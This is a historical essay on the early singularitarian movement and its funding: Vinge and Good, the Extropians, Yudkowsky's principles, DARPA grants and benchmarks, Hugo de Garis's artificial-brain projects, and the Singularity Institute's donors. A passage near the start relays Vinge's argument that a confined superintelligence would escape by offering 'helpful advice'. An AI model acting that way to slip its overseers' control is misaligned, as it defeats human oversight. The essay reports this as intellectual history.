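# The early singularitarians and the government and private money behind their AI research

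## Who the singularitarians were and how AI research was paid for

The singularitarians were a small movement, active from the 1990s to the early 2010s, whose members believed that machines more intelligent than people were coming and that someone ought to build them, or at least make them safe. They started mailing lists and wrote manifestos before they had funding. Few of the usual funders of artificial intelligence (AI) research supported this kind of work. Some singularitarians received government money, while others, above all the Singularity Institute, which began in 2000, relied on private donors. Critics have since charged that dependence on funders distorted the field's forecasts and its choice of problems. Judging that charge requires knowing who paid, how much and on what terms.

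### The idea of a singularity

The singularitarians' core argument is older than their movement. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, most likely with vast artificial neural circuitry, and he held that human survival depended on building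 it early. The movement later shared his urgency and his concern about control, though his argument mentions control only briefly.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the event its name. In a January 1983 passage from the magazine *Omni*, reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge predicted that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will reach a "singularity" and pass beyond human understanding, as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. He explained the idea more fully in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhumanly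 intelligent entity. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and from that trend Vinge concluded that superhuman intelligence would arrive within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying so for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates: he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. The extrapolation is less certain than those dates suggest, because predicting when computers will match the brain requires knowing how much computing a brain does, and Vinge himself reported wide disagreement about that. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to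 forty years. A minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while a few others suspected that the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and to arrive only after the hardware.

Vinge also argued in the essay that nobody could stop the singularity, because every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that banning it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought confinement would fail too, since a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally set it free. Strict built-in rules would make a machine less able than its unrestrained rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. People could still choose the starting conditions, as with the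 small push that sets off an avalanche, though Vinge admitted that the right push might not be obvious. He based these arguments on reasoning about incentives and did not examine any actual ban. But a reader who accepted them had little reason to campaign for a ban and good reason to start a project, which would need funding.

### The Extropians and a new word

Many of the people who drew that conclusion had met among the Extropians, a libertarian futurist circle centred in California. Max More, a British philosophy student born Max O'Connor, founded it with a fellow graduate student who wrote as T. O. Morrow. In 1988 they published fifty copies of the first issue of their magazine, *Extropy*. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002), a history of the groups that wanted to use technology to go beyond human limits, dates the Extropians' email list to 1991, their institute to 1992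 and their first conference to 1994. The Extropians hoped for much longer lives, stronger minds and expansion into space. They also believed in "spontaneous order", the idea that free people coordinate better without a central authority.

Hughes writes that the Extropians saw the state as a potential threat to their own self-transformation. Max More had coined the term "deep anarchy" in 1989 for the view that the state has no real existence and that people can abolish it only by changing what they believe and do. The term was still in the Extropian word list that More (2001) posted twelve years later. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had worked with one Extropian and corresponded with others, wrote in *The Extropian Creed* (2000) that the vast majority wanted to abolish government totally or nearly so. Goertzel was a critic of the creed, and his claim is stronger than the only available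 count supports. In a poll of the email list in early 2002, which Hughes reports, 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or anarchist, and another 15% chose other political labels, most of them for a minimal state. By then More had softened the official principles, replacing "spontaneous order" with an "open society" under the rule of law. Respondents to the same poll expected the next event that would radically reshape humanity's future to come, on average, in 2017.

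Mark Plus, whom The Observer (1995) listed among the notable Extropians, coined the word "singularitarian" in 1991 for a person who believes that a singularity will come. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young Extropian who thought a machine smarter than people could solve the group's other puzzles, adopted the word. By late 1996 he wanted some distance from the group. In a message that Twirlip of Greymist (1996), another member of the list, quoted in reply, Yudkowsky told fellow enthusiasts to avoid the word "Extropian" where they could, since "we are packaging the idea of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". He later recalled that when he decided to build his own movement, he asked Plus for "ownership of the word" and got it. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, quotes this remark in its entry on the term.

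In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) redefined a singularitarian from a believer in the Singularity to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". The Singularity had to come about through technology, with no mysticism in the engineering, and it had to be for everyone, so a person who wanted a private singularity did not qualify. Further principles described opinions that most of the community shared. Under the heading "Nonsuppression", Yudkowsky opposed any attempt to ban or regulate a dangerous technology, even nanotechnology, which he believed would inevitably lead to a short war across the whole planet. He argued that a ban in the democracies would hand the work to rogue states or terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would prepare the ground for a law against AI. He traced these attitudes to anarchocapitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace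 the state. His objection was to coercion, however, and he did not discuss in this document whether a singularitarian might accept a public grant.

Yudkowsky explained his view of private funding with an example in which Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to do the work. In his view, Alice is not Bob's patron and Bob owes her no gratitude, because all three are using one another to reach a goal they already share. He conceded that it remained to be seen how well this would work in practice. The example doesn't cover the case in which Alice and Bob share the goal but disagree about how to reach it. Bob would then know that Alice could refuse to give him more money.

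The activist meaning of "singularitarian" never fully replaced the looser one. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called himself a singularitarian in a 2005 book without adopting Yudkowsky's principles, and other writers have applied the label to anyone who predicts a singularity. The meaning of "singularity" also became looser. In a March 2000 letter to a programmers' magazine, which he reposted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (2001) complained that people now used the word for rapid change in general. The older sense is more useful for tracing the funding. It refers to the supposed point at which machines exceed human intelligence and people can no longer predict the future.

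### How governments paid for AI research

American AI researchers of the time normally sought grants or contracts from government agencies. Companies, NASA and the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that supports basic research, paid for some work, but the Department of Defense paid the most. *AI/CS funders*, an undated lecture slide, puts the department's share of US computer science research funding at more than 80%, excluding high-performance computing. The slide gives no source for the figure, so it is only a rough guide to who dominated.

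For most of AI's first three decades, research funding came on very loose terms. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) reconstructs this history from archives, 45 interviews and a count of 90,000 research papers. Its account centres on DARPA, the US defence department's agency for advanced research. J. C. R. Licklider, who directed the agency's early computing work from 1962 to 1964, had the motto "Fund people, not projects!" In 1963 the agency gave the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) $2.2 million, more than $20 million in 2023 dollars. For decades afterwards, leading groups at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon received grants of two to three million dollars a year. The programme managers often lacked the knowledge to judge the results, so, according to a history that DARPA commissioned, they watched how nervous a speaker looked and how the other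 grant holders reacted.

That arrangement broke down in the 1980s. Investors had put a lot of money into expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules that specialists write by hand. The programs did well on narrow jobs but failed badly outside them, and cheaper personal computers undercut them. The advances researchers had promised did not come. Start-ups closed, the open-ended grants disappeared, and many academics left for industry. John Makhoul, who worked on speech recognition at the time, told Koch and Peterson that "AI" had become a dirty word.

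In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a different way to award grants. Researchers would compete on a common task, running their programs on data they had never seen. The most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to disclose its methods. Sears's colleague Charles Wayne organised the first contest, in speech recognition, in 1987. A statistical model from the firm BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon. The following year, with five more teams competing, BBN's model won decisively. This kind of contest, now known as benchmarking, spread to image recognition and other areas, and in time a record score became almost a requirement for publication at the main conferences. DARPA chose the problems and divided them into measurable tasks that a team could realistically complete, which one researcher complained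 was "like being in first grade again".

Open-ended work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do, could not do well in such a contest. Yudkowsky, for example, wanted to write a "seed AI", a program of moderate intelligence that could make itself increasingly smart by modifying its own code. A half-finished seed AI would lose to a specialised system at transcribing speech or recognising digits. The loss would not show whether the finished program would work, but the sponsor would have no other score to judge it by. Research on how to keep such a machine safe was at an even greater disadvantage, because no machine existed to supply the data for a test.

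The sponsors narrowed their funding because, after paying for open-ended research for a quarter of a century, they had got only puzzles, simplified chess problems and simulated robots moving simulated blocks. The linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called the belief that such successes would lead to general intelligence "the fallacy of the first step". Koch and Peterson argue that AI made its most dramatic progress after researchers gave up control of their own agenda, and largely because they did. They also think the narrowing shut out other promising lines of work. Their evidence concerns American agencies, mainly DARPA. Governments elsewhere set their own terms, some of them far more welcoming.

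### Kinds of money and kinds of bias

Funders supported the singularitarians in four ways, which differ mainly in how much control the giver keeps.

| Kind of support | What it is | What the giver controls |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | A donation that the recipient may spend as it likes | Whether to give again |
| Project grant | Money for a stated piece of work, usually after review and with reports due | The topic, and often the timetable |
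| Matching funds | Money that a payer releases only if another party pays an agreed share | Whether the project starts at all, jointly with the other party |
| In-kind support | Help other than money, such as premises, staff time or the use of a name | Continued use of whatever it lends |

Matching funds can give a small funder control over much more money than it contributes. If a ministry adds three dollars for every dollar from a company, the company decides how all four are spent.

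A simple measure of an organisation's financial dependence is its largest-funder share, the percentage of its yearly income that comes from its biggest funder. An institute that receives $500,000 in a year, $300,000 of it from one donor, has a share of 60%. The measure is crude because it leaves out in-kind support, can change sharply from year to year in a small organisation, and does not account for how involved the donor is in the work.

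Dependence on funders can bias a field in two ways. The first is a selection effect, in which funders choose which people and ideas survive. Suppose twelve researchers have honest forecasts for AGI ranging from ten years to a hundred. A donor drawn to urgent problems pays the four with the shortest forecasts, and the other eight find different jobs. The average forecast among those still publishing becomes much shorter, though none of the twelve has changed their mind. The second is an adaptation effect, in which researchers change what they study or say to please a funder. A computer scientist who wants to study how a learning program's goals change over time might hear that a foundation is paying for work on medical diagnosis, rewrite her proposal, win the grant and spend three years on diagnosis.

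The history of DARPA's grants includes cases that resemble both selection and adaptation. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who pioneered expert systems, recalled that outsiders saw an "in" group and an "out" group, and that students of a handful of founders were in, an example of selection. In the early 1970s the same researchers had to justify their projects by military usefulness, although Feigenbaum said that "what we all knew about the military could be put in a thimble". This looks like adaptation, but it barely went beyond the paperwork, because DARPA's staff ended up writing the military passages, and the researchers never saw them. The turn to benchmarks changed the work itself. Some researchers took up the new tasks while others left the field, so the two effects are hard to separate in that case.

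Telling adaptation from selection requires following individuals over time. If a person's forecasts or topics shift once the money arrives, they may have adapted to the funding, or they may have honestly changed their mind. If individuals' forecasts and topics stay the same while the field's membership changes, selection is the more likely explanation. Both effects are easier when the largest funder provides a high share of the money, but a high share doesn't prove that either occurred.

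## Hugo de Garis: public money for artificial brains in Japan, Belgium and China

Hugo de Garis spent most of two decades trying to build artificial brains, and public or publicly backed bodies in Japan, Belgium and China paid for much of the work. He was an Australian who had studied theoretical physics before turning to AI. He predicted that such machines would become godlike and that people would go to war over whether to build them. The Extropians followed his progress. Leitl (1997), in *FYI:COMP:de Garis*, told their mailing list that he had a contract for new hardware, and eleven months later Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, checked whether he was on schedule.

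De Garis called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects. He set out his forecast in a 2005 book, *The Artilect War*, and summarised it for an interviewer, Nason (2007), in *Hugo de Garis*. People would split into "Cosmists", for whom building artilects is almost a religion, and "Terrans", who fear that artilects would exterminate humanity. The Terrans would have to strike first, while they could still win. De Garis expected billions of deaths, a number he got by extending a graph of deaths in major wars over the previous two centuries. The graph is weak support for such a specific prediction, since it cannot show that this quarrel will lead to a war. When Nason asked why he went on building, de Garis answered that a strong Cosmist ranks the creation of artilects above the survival of humanity. He leaned that way himself. Yudkowsky's principles, which required a Singularity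 for everyone, would have excluded him, but he was a singularitarian in the looser sense.

### Breeding the parts of a brain

De Garis wanted to breed a brain's circuits rather than design them by hand. He planned to breed thousands of small neural networks, each for one simple job, and have people join them together. *An artificial brain* (De Garis and Korkin, 2001) explains the method. Michael Korkin's company, Genobyte, built the hardware in Colorado.

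Each small network, or module, grows inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells. The cube is a cellular automaton, a grid in which every cell changes its state at each time step based on its neighbours' states. A long string of ones and zeros, called the "chromosome", determines where the artificial neurons are and which way their branches grow. Some branches carry signals away from a neuron and others bring signals in. Each incoming signal raises or lowers the neuron's counter by one, and the neuron fires when the count passes a threshold, usually two.

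The machine then feeds test signals into the module and scores how closely its output matches what the engineer wanted. It does this for about a hundred modules, discards the worst, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this for several hundred generations. It stores the best module in memory and starts on the next one. Finally, human "brain architects" specify how the modules connect, for example that the second output of module 3102 feeds the 134th input of module 63195.

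On a special-purpose computer from MIT, breeding one module took up to 69 minutes, so a brain of 10,000 modules would have taken about 500 days, according to de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000) in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*. Their CAM-Brain Machine used 72 chips with circuits that software could rewire, and they expected it to breed a module in about a second.

People would then become the bottleneck. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour for an engineer to think up each module's job and its test, and estimated that sixteen people could get through 64,000 modules in two years. The estimate allows no time for getting the modules to work together, which was the untested part of the plan. The engineers would not have understood the modules, which would have made a faulty brain very hard to repair. De Garis and his co-authors accepted this lack of understanding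 as a drawback of evolution, which they thought gave better engineering but worse science.

### Kyoto, 1993 to 2000

De Garis ran the Brain Builder Group at ATR, a telecommunications research institute in Kyoto, from 1993 until February 2000. In 1993 the project aimed to build an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. In a 1997 seminar abstract, *ATR's BILLION NEURON ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*, de Garis still expected to meet that goal. By the end of that year he wanted to have the project's machine, a robot kitten and the design of a 10,000-module brain to control the kitten. He hoped that Japan would then put 2,000 engineers to work on a national brain of ten million modules. ATR held the rights to the machine jointly with the Key Technologies Center, a government-backed investment body.

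The machine arrived in 1999, and the group began using it for research that December. By then the target had shrunk to at most 40 million neurons, though according to the ATR report a billion was "still reachable if we really want". The 40 million referred to the machine's capacity. Its memory could hold 32,768 modules of up to 1,152 neurons each, or about 37.7 million neurons in total. Doubling the number of modules gives roughly the 75 million that de Garis announced later. Neither figure shows how many modules had been bred or connected.

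The modules that the report describes existed only in software simulations. One computed "exclusive or", switching on when exactly one of its two inputs was on. It scored 240 out of a possible 256, and signal delays made a perfect score impossible. Another worked as a timer, staying silent for 30 ticks, firing for 20 and going silent again. A third fired more often when a line moved across a grid of inputs than when random points lit up. These results show that evolution could produce useful small circuits in this medium. The group's first results from the hardware, published in 2001, still concerned single modules.

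The robot kitten never received its artificial brain. *Hugo de Garis*, an older version of his Wikipedia entry preserved on Knowledge (XXG), states that the project failed to produce a working robot controller and that ATR ended it in February 2001, when it closed the whole laboratory that housed the group.

On a web page he wrote later, while applying for new grants, de Garis put the Japanese funding for this work at $400,000. *Hugo de Garis*, an index of the sources behind the Wikipedia entry, preserves the figure. The amount almost certainly excludes seven years of salaries, because a single CAM-Brain Machine cost about $500,000.

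### Brussels and Utah, 2000 to 2006

De Garis moved to Starlab, a private laboratory in Brussels that did long-range research under the motto "A place where one hundred years means nothing". A Belgian holding company had founded Starlab, and the European Commission had paid for its feasibility study and business plan. In February 2001 de Garis and Korkin predicted that a kitten with an artificial brain of 75 million neurons would be running around the lab in about two years.

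On his web pages de Garis wrote that he had "heard officially" that the Brussels government had accepted a grant worth $1 million for the project, "over a third" of its total budget for scientific research, which would put that budget under $3 million. He is the only source for this claim, and other accounts name different payers. A former colleague's memoir, *starlab singularity and nuclear armageddon* (2023), attributes a grant of one million euros to the European Union, while the old Wikipedia entry credits the government of Belgium. All three probably describe the same money, since the amount and the purpose match. The regional government is the most likely payer, because de Garis wrote closest to the event and also reported meeting the president of the Brussels government. It is less certain that it paid the full sum before Starlab failed.

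Starlab bought its own CAM-Brain Machine for $500,000, and it arrived in the summer of 2000. According to de Garis's account, which Broderick (2002) reposted to the Extropians in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, the old building had poor air conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut the power. The machine worked after Starlab moved to larger premises, but the chief executive did not pay the full price, and the hardware designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis had $100,000 of his own money in Starlab and was reluctant to press the chief executive to pay. He was still hoping for a bridging loan when the laboratory went bankrupt in June 2001. His account is one side of a bitter quarrel, but in it he admits, against his own interest, that he had seen the machine running for only about a month.

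Four such machines existed, and by 2002 de Garis supposed that three were sitting unused in Japan and Europe. He had taken a post at Utah State University, where he promised a new brain-building machine, with a new brain, every five years (KurzweilAI, *AI researcher Hugo de Garis joins Utah State University Computer Science department*, 2001). He applied to "the usual sources" for a grant, and meanwhile his group took up quantum algorithms. When he told Nason the history of the project in 2007, he went straight from the bankruptcy to a $1,500 circuit board and a new team in China.

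### Why he preferred China

De Garis moved to Wuhan University in 2006 and later to Xiamen University. He blamed the American grant system for his departure. He argued that state governments were paying a falling share of their universities' costs, so the universities took 40% to 60% of the grants their professors won, and hired new professors only if they could prove they were good at "scraping up money". He thought researchers would leave for China if it offered higher salaries and "less stressful hunting of grant money".

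Much of what de Garis said about China in this comparison was a forecast. He did not expect Western researchers to come in large numbers until China was rich and democratic. He predicted that it would become a democracy within ten to fifteen years, but it did not. His colleague Ben Goertzel wrote from more direct observation, after four weeks in the country. In *Will China Build AGI First?*, Goertzel (2009) wrote that China's research funding system had no "chip on its shoulder" about AI, because the country had never been through an "AI winter", the loss of money and trust that follows failed promises. But he also found salaries low and his own discussions about funding confusing. Both men had reasons to view China favourably, since de Garis had already moved there and Goertzel was considering it.

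### The China Brain Project

In 2008 de Garis announced a four-year grant of 3 million yuan, about $436,000, to build China's first artificial brain. That October *The China-Brain Project*, by de Garis, Zhou and colleagues, gave the budget as 10.5 million yuan, about $1.5 million at the same exchange rate. Both figures are for a four-year project starting in 2008 with the same aim, so adding them would probably count some money twice. Most likely a single project's budget grew, and the 3 million was its first part. The rest may have come with "key lab" support from Fujian province, which the October paper mentions without giving an amount. Wood (2009), in *The China Brain project and the future of industry*, passed on a conference-goer's message that de Garis had "already received" all 10.5 million, but with three years left to run, the project may only have been promised that sum.

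The plan was to breed 10,000 to 50,000 modules and use them to control a robot with hundreds of behaviours. About twenty people, eight of them professors, worked on it. After six months they had a new type of neural network that could recognise images. They trained a module on three photographs of one person and three each of two others, and it picked out further photographs of the first person. A module that had learned to detect shoes rejected faces about 95% of the time. The team also found that an ordinary computer could run tens of thousands of modules fast enough to control a robot. The modules in this test were dummies with made-up connection strengths, so the result, like the neuron counts in Kyoto, measured only the hardware's capacity.

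Meanwhile the team bought the robot, a waist-high Nao costing about $20,000, from a French company, and decided to control its movements with the manufacturer's software instead of evolved modules. The team had not yet built the first "micro-brain", of about a dozen modules. De Garis retired in 2010, a year before the project was due to end. *The China Brain Project* (de Garis, Chen and Goertzel, 2011) still described a project to build the brain, and there is no good evidence that the team ever finished it.

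### What the sponsors thought they were buying

ATR and the Key Technologies Center licensed Genobyte to make and sell CAM-Brain Machines, so they presumably saw the machines as a research tool that others would buy. In the Chinese paper, de Garis expected artificial brains for home robots to be the world's biggest business by about 2030, and he wanted China to dominate it through a state agency modeled on NASA. He and his allies planned to take this proposal to two government ministers.

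The projects also used robots to help win funding. The ATR report acknowledges that the group chose a kitten to attract the media, because publicity would make funding after 2001 more likely. In Xiamen, the team worried that nobody could see modules inside a computer, and hoped the robot would impress observers enough for the money to continue. When Chinese university officials discussed funding with Goertzel in 2009, he showed them the lab's robot. Unlike the sponsors of DARPA's contests, who had scores to compare with those of rival programs, officials could learn very little about the evolved modules from watching the robot, because its movements came from its manufacturer's software.

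De Garis adapted his demonstrations and sales pitch to his funders, but he went on openly predicting the war. The Chinese paper mentions neither artilects nor a war, yet *The Artilect War* had come out in Chinese in 2007, the year before the Xiamen grant began. At Starlab, according to the colleague's memoir, he proposed hanging a full-size replica of the Nagasaki bomb over the colleague's bed as a reminder of their responsibility. The replica was a prop from a television documentary about his ideas. The forecasts did not disqualify him, and they brought publicity, which he believed helped with funding. They also brought ridicule from other researchers, among them Chris Malcolm, who called them "entertaining science fiction horror stories". That may have lost him grants in the United States, where such colleagues would have reviewed his applications. Elsewhere his projects stopped because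 a laboratory closed, a company went bankrupt and he retired.

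## The Singularity Institute and its private donors, 2000 to 2012

While de Garis moved from one public sponsor to the next, Eliezer Yudkowsky built an organisation funded by individual donors. He founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins). Its early tax returns gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Friendly AI was the institute's name for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for people. In January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its older web pages now carry that name.

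### The Atkins years

The Atkinses provided the founding money. How much they gave is unclear, because the fullest account of the early finances, *SIAI* (2011), starts in 2002. A LessWrong reader with no ties to the institute wrote it after working through the institute's Form 990s, the annual returns that most US tax-exempt organisations file.

The institute became tax-exempt in 2001 and began taking donations that April. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through grants for AI research. According to its tax returns, no public funds went into these grants, because he was also an officer. If "public funds" means donations from outsiders, the money must have come from the founders' circle, most likely the Atkinses.

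The Singularity Institute was very small, with about $32,000 left at the end of 2004. It started work on Flare, a programming language for AI, in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003. Staff later explained that Yudkowsky had decided it was the wrong problem. With a project grant, he would have had to explain that to a sponsor who was expecting a programming language, but the Atkinses had founded the institute with him, so he could simply change course.

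In 2003 Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed programmers and an executive director. Tyler Emerson took the director's job in March 2004. In February 2005 the institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, much closer to the technology investors who soon paid for most of its work.

### Peter Thiel and the matching challenges

The most important of these investors was Peter Thiel, a libertarian who had co-founded the online payments company PayPal and made tens of millions of dollars when eBay bought it. On 20 December 2005 the institute opened a two-month "Singularity Challenge", in which Thiel would match other people's donations up to a total of $100,000. He joined the institute's board of advisers six days before the challenge closed.

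In a matching challenge, a backer pledges to match each dollar the public gives before a deadline, up to a set amount. If the public had given $60,000 in the first challenge, Thiel would have added $60,000 and kept the other $40,000 of his pledge. The institute ran these challenges repeatedly.

| When | Advertised sum | Who put up the match |
|---|---|---|
| December 2005 to February 2006 | $100,000 | Thiel |
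| From May 2007 | $400,000 | Thiel, reportedly for half |
| Until February 2010 | $100,000 | A group of donors |
| December 2010 to January 2011 | $125,000 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans |
| Summer 2011 | $125,000 | About twenty named backers |
| December 2012 to January 2013 | $115,000 | Several major donors, including Evans |

The advertised sums can differ from what the Institute received. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) announced a $400,000 drive backed by Thiel, whose half would be $200,000. The tax returns, as reported in *SIAI*, show $125,000 from him for that year. Either the public gave too little to release his full match, or some of his money arrived in another year.

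The deadline gave the institute a reason to press people who might otherwise put off giving. Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, relayed its appeal on the last day of the drive that closed in February 2010, when it was still $11,840 short of its $100,000 goal. Donors could pay for particular research papers, but only two papers received money this way, and nearly everyone gave to general funds.

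A match doubles a small donor's gift only if the backer would otherwise have kept the money. During the summer 2011 drive, a reader of LessWrong, the institute's discussion site, doubted that the backers would have, since most of them gave to the institute anyway. One backer replied with an explicitly non-binding plan for $1,100 of matching money. The institute would get all of it if the drive reached its target. Otherwise the institute would get a proportionate share, and the rest would pay for a party. For most backers, a match was probably partly a real condition and partly a way to advertise a gift they already meant to make.

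American tax law gave the institute another reason to want small donations. A public charity has to show that enough of its support comes from the public, preferably at least a third. Gifts from any one donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over several years. Suppose a charity takes in $2 million over that period, half from one donor and half from five hundred people who give $2,000 each. Only $40,000 of the large donor's million counts, while the small gifts count in full, so public support comes to 52%. Without the small donors, it would be at most 4%. The institute once warned its supporters that it was running short of public support, and that small gifts would allow it to accept more from large donors.

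### How much depended on Thiel

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme, and some of his colleagues. They said the institute spent about $500,000 a year. Over the previous year it had raised $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from Thiel. Thiel, its largest funder, therefore provided between 36% and 50% of its income.

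These were rough figures given in conversation. Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, wrote afterwards that gross receipts for 2009 had been $631,794 and that those for 2010 would be higher. The returns collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* confirm this. Revenue in 2010 was $914,898, including $756,002 in contributions and $158,891 from services, in practice the institute's annual conference. Thiel's $250,000 was 27% of the year's revenue if it arrived in 2010, or 26% if it arrived early in 2011, when revenue was $946,356.

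Contributions are a fairer base than total revenue, because most of the conference's income went to its own expenses. Thiel's share of contributions was 33% in 2010, or 38% if the gift belongs to 2011. He was still by far the most important donor, but losing him would have been less dangerous than the interview suggested. Without his money the institute would have taken in about $665,000 in 2010, slightly more than the $644,669 it spent. It ended the year with net assets of about $440,000, enough for eight months at that rate of spending.

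The institute had already had other large donors for some time. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. *SIAI* expected to find a broad base of small donors, but found that these three gifts made up most of that year's donations.

Most of the money went to staff and fellows. According to Karnofsky's notes, Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, Willey about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The fellows programme cost another $15,000 a month. Together these come to $406,000 a year, about four-fifths of the spending the staff estimated. The 2009 return shows about $95,000 for Yudkowsky, but he explained that the payroll company had counted his January 2010 pay in 2009.

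In November 2009 Willey, then an intern, discovered that a former contractor had been embezzling from the institute. On its return for that year, the institute reported losing $118,803 to the embezzlement, or 19% of the year's receipts. It pressed criminal charges, promoted Willey to chief compliance officer, and gave board members access to its bank accounts so they could watch for unusual payments.

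The board changed at about the same time. By the spring of 2011, according to a comment published with *SIAI*, it consisted of Vassar, Yudkowsky and three major recent donors. With a majority of the five seats, the donors could in principle have replaced the management or changed the programme. There is no sign that they did so, but their majority gave them more power than Thiel had as an adviser, even though his gifts were larger.

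The institute could have tried to earn more of its own income. Karnofsky suggested that a group with special insight into AI should be able to sell products in harmless areas such as speech recognition or translation. The staff replied that publishing generally useful methods could help someone build an unfriendly AI first. This reasoning kept the institute dependent on donors, though it is far from certain that the institute had anything to sell.

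### The Summit, LessWrong and the fellows

The institute found its supporters largely through three activities, starting with the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it founded with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. The first Summit was held at Stanford University on 13 May 2006, and later ones in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Speakers included academics, inventors and sceptics as well as the institute's own staff. Admission was free until 2008, when the institute began charging and taking sponsorship. More than 600 people came in 2010, the first year the Summit made a surplus. Income from services, presumably nearly all from the Summit, rose to $282,134 in 2011, or 30% of revenue. The institute sold the conference to Singularity University in December 2012.

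The Summit gave the institute publicity, but it is less clear that it brought in large donors. Thiel had begun giving before the first one, and Tallinn was already a donor when he first spoke there in 2011. The Summit may have done more to keep large donors interested, since Thiel spoke at four of the seven Summits. *SIAI* plausibly credits the Summit with helping later fundraising, but names no donor who came that way.

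There is better evidence that LessWrong brought the institute supporters. Yudkowsky started the site in February 2009 as a place to discuss rationality, and that spring he finished a long series of essays there on reasoning and AI. Many participants in the fellows programme had first come across the institute through the site. *SIAI* includes a first-person account of how a reader became a donor. The reader, who had never given to the institute, read on LessWrong about its fellows and its "rationality boot camp", pledged enough to send one person to the camp, checked the institute's tax returns and then decided to give more. During the summer 2011 challenge, readers announced gifts of $500, $2,000 and $10,000 in the comments, and one reported giving an entire bank balance of $5,100. Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began publishing in 2010, also publicised the institute, and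 at least four of the major donors of 2013 had first heard of the organisation through it.

The Visiting Fellows programme, which began in 2009, brought students and researchers to the institute for two or three months at a time. They received room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. They wrote papers and talks, and by early 2011 they were trying to model what "friendliness" in a machine would mean. Murray told Karnofsky that the programme had "almost paid for itself in terms of donations". The programme cost $15,000 a month, so that would mean donations of less than $180,000 a year. The claim is only weak evidence, because Murray ran the programme and gave no breakdown. The institute ended the programme in its existing form in March 2011.

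### What Thiel and Tallinn wanted

In late 2010 Thiel invited about two hundred wealthy people to hear short talks by eight of the groups he supported, including the Singularity Institute. His foundation would match each guest's donations made before New Year's Day, up to $1,000 per group. If every guest had given the institute $1,000, it would have received about $400,000, half of it from the foundation. At the event Thiel distinguished "extensive" technologies, which copy what already works, from "intensive" ones, which make the best things in the world dramatically better. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports that he admitted all eight groups might sound "really weird and really strange" to outsiders, but he thought anything that nobody had done before was bound to seem weird. He thus made the same case for the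 institute as for floating cities and reversing ageing, and it did not depend on a view about AI risk.

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, gave a different reason. Staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas, and had found nobody. MIRI's *Announcing the Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* (2010) quotes him. He wrote that people dominate the planet because they are its most intelligent species, and that "this century we are going to cede that crown to machines". He expected machines to steer history from then on, with only one chance to get the transition right, and he had found no organisation on his side of the world that took the problem as seriously as the institute did.

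Thiel was backing a radical technology, while Tallinn was trying to prevent a disaster. Unrestricted gifts let the institute accept money from both without choosing between their goals.

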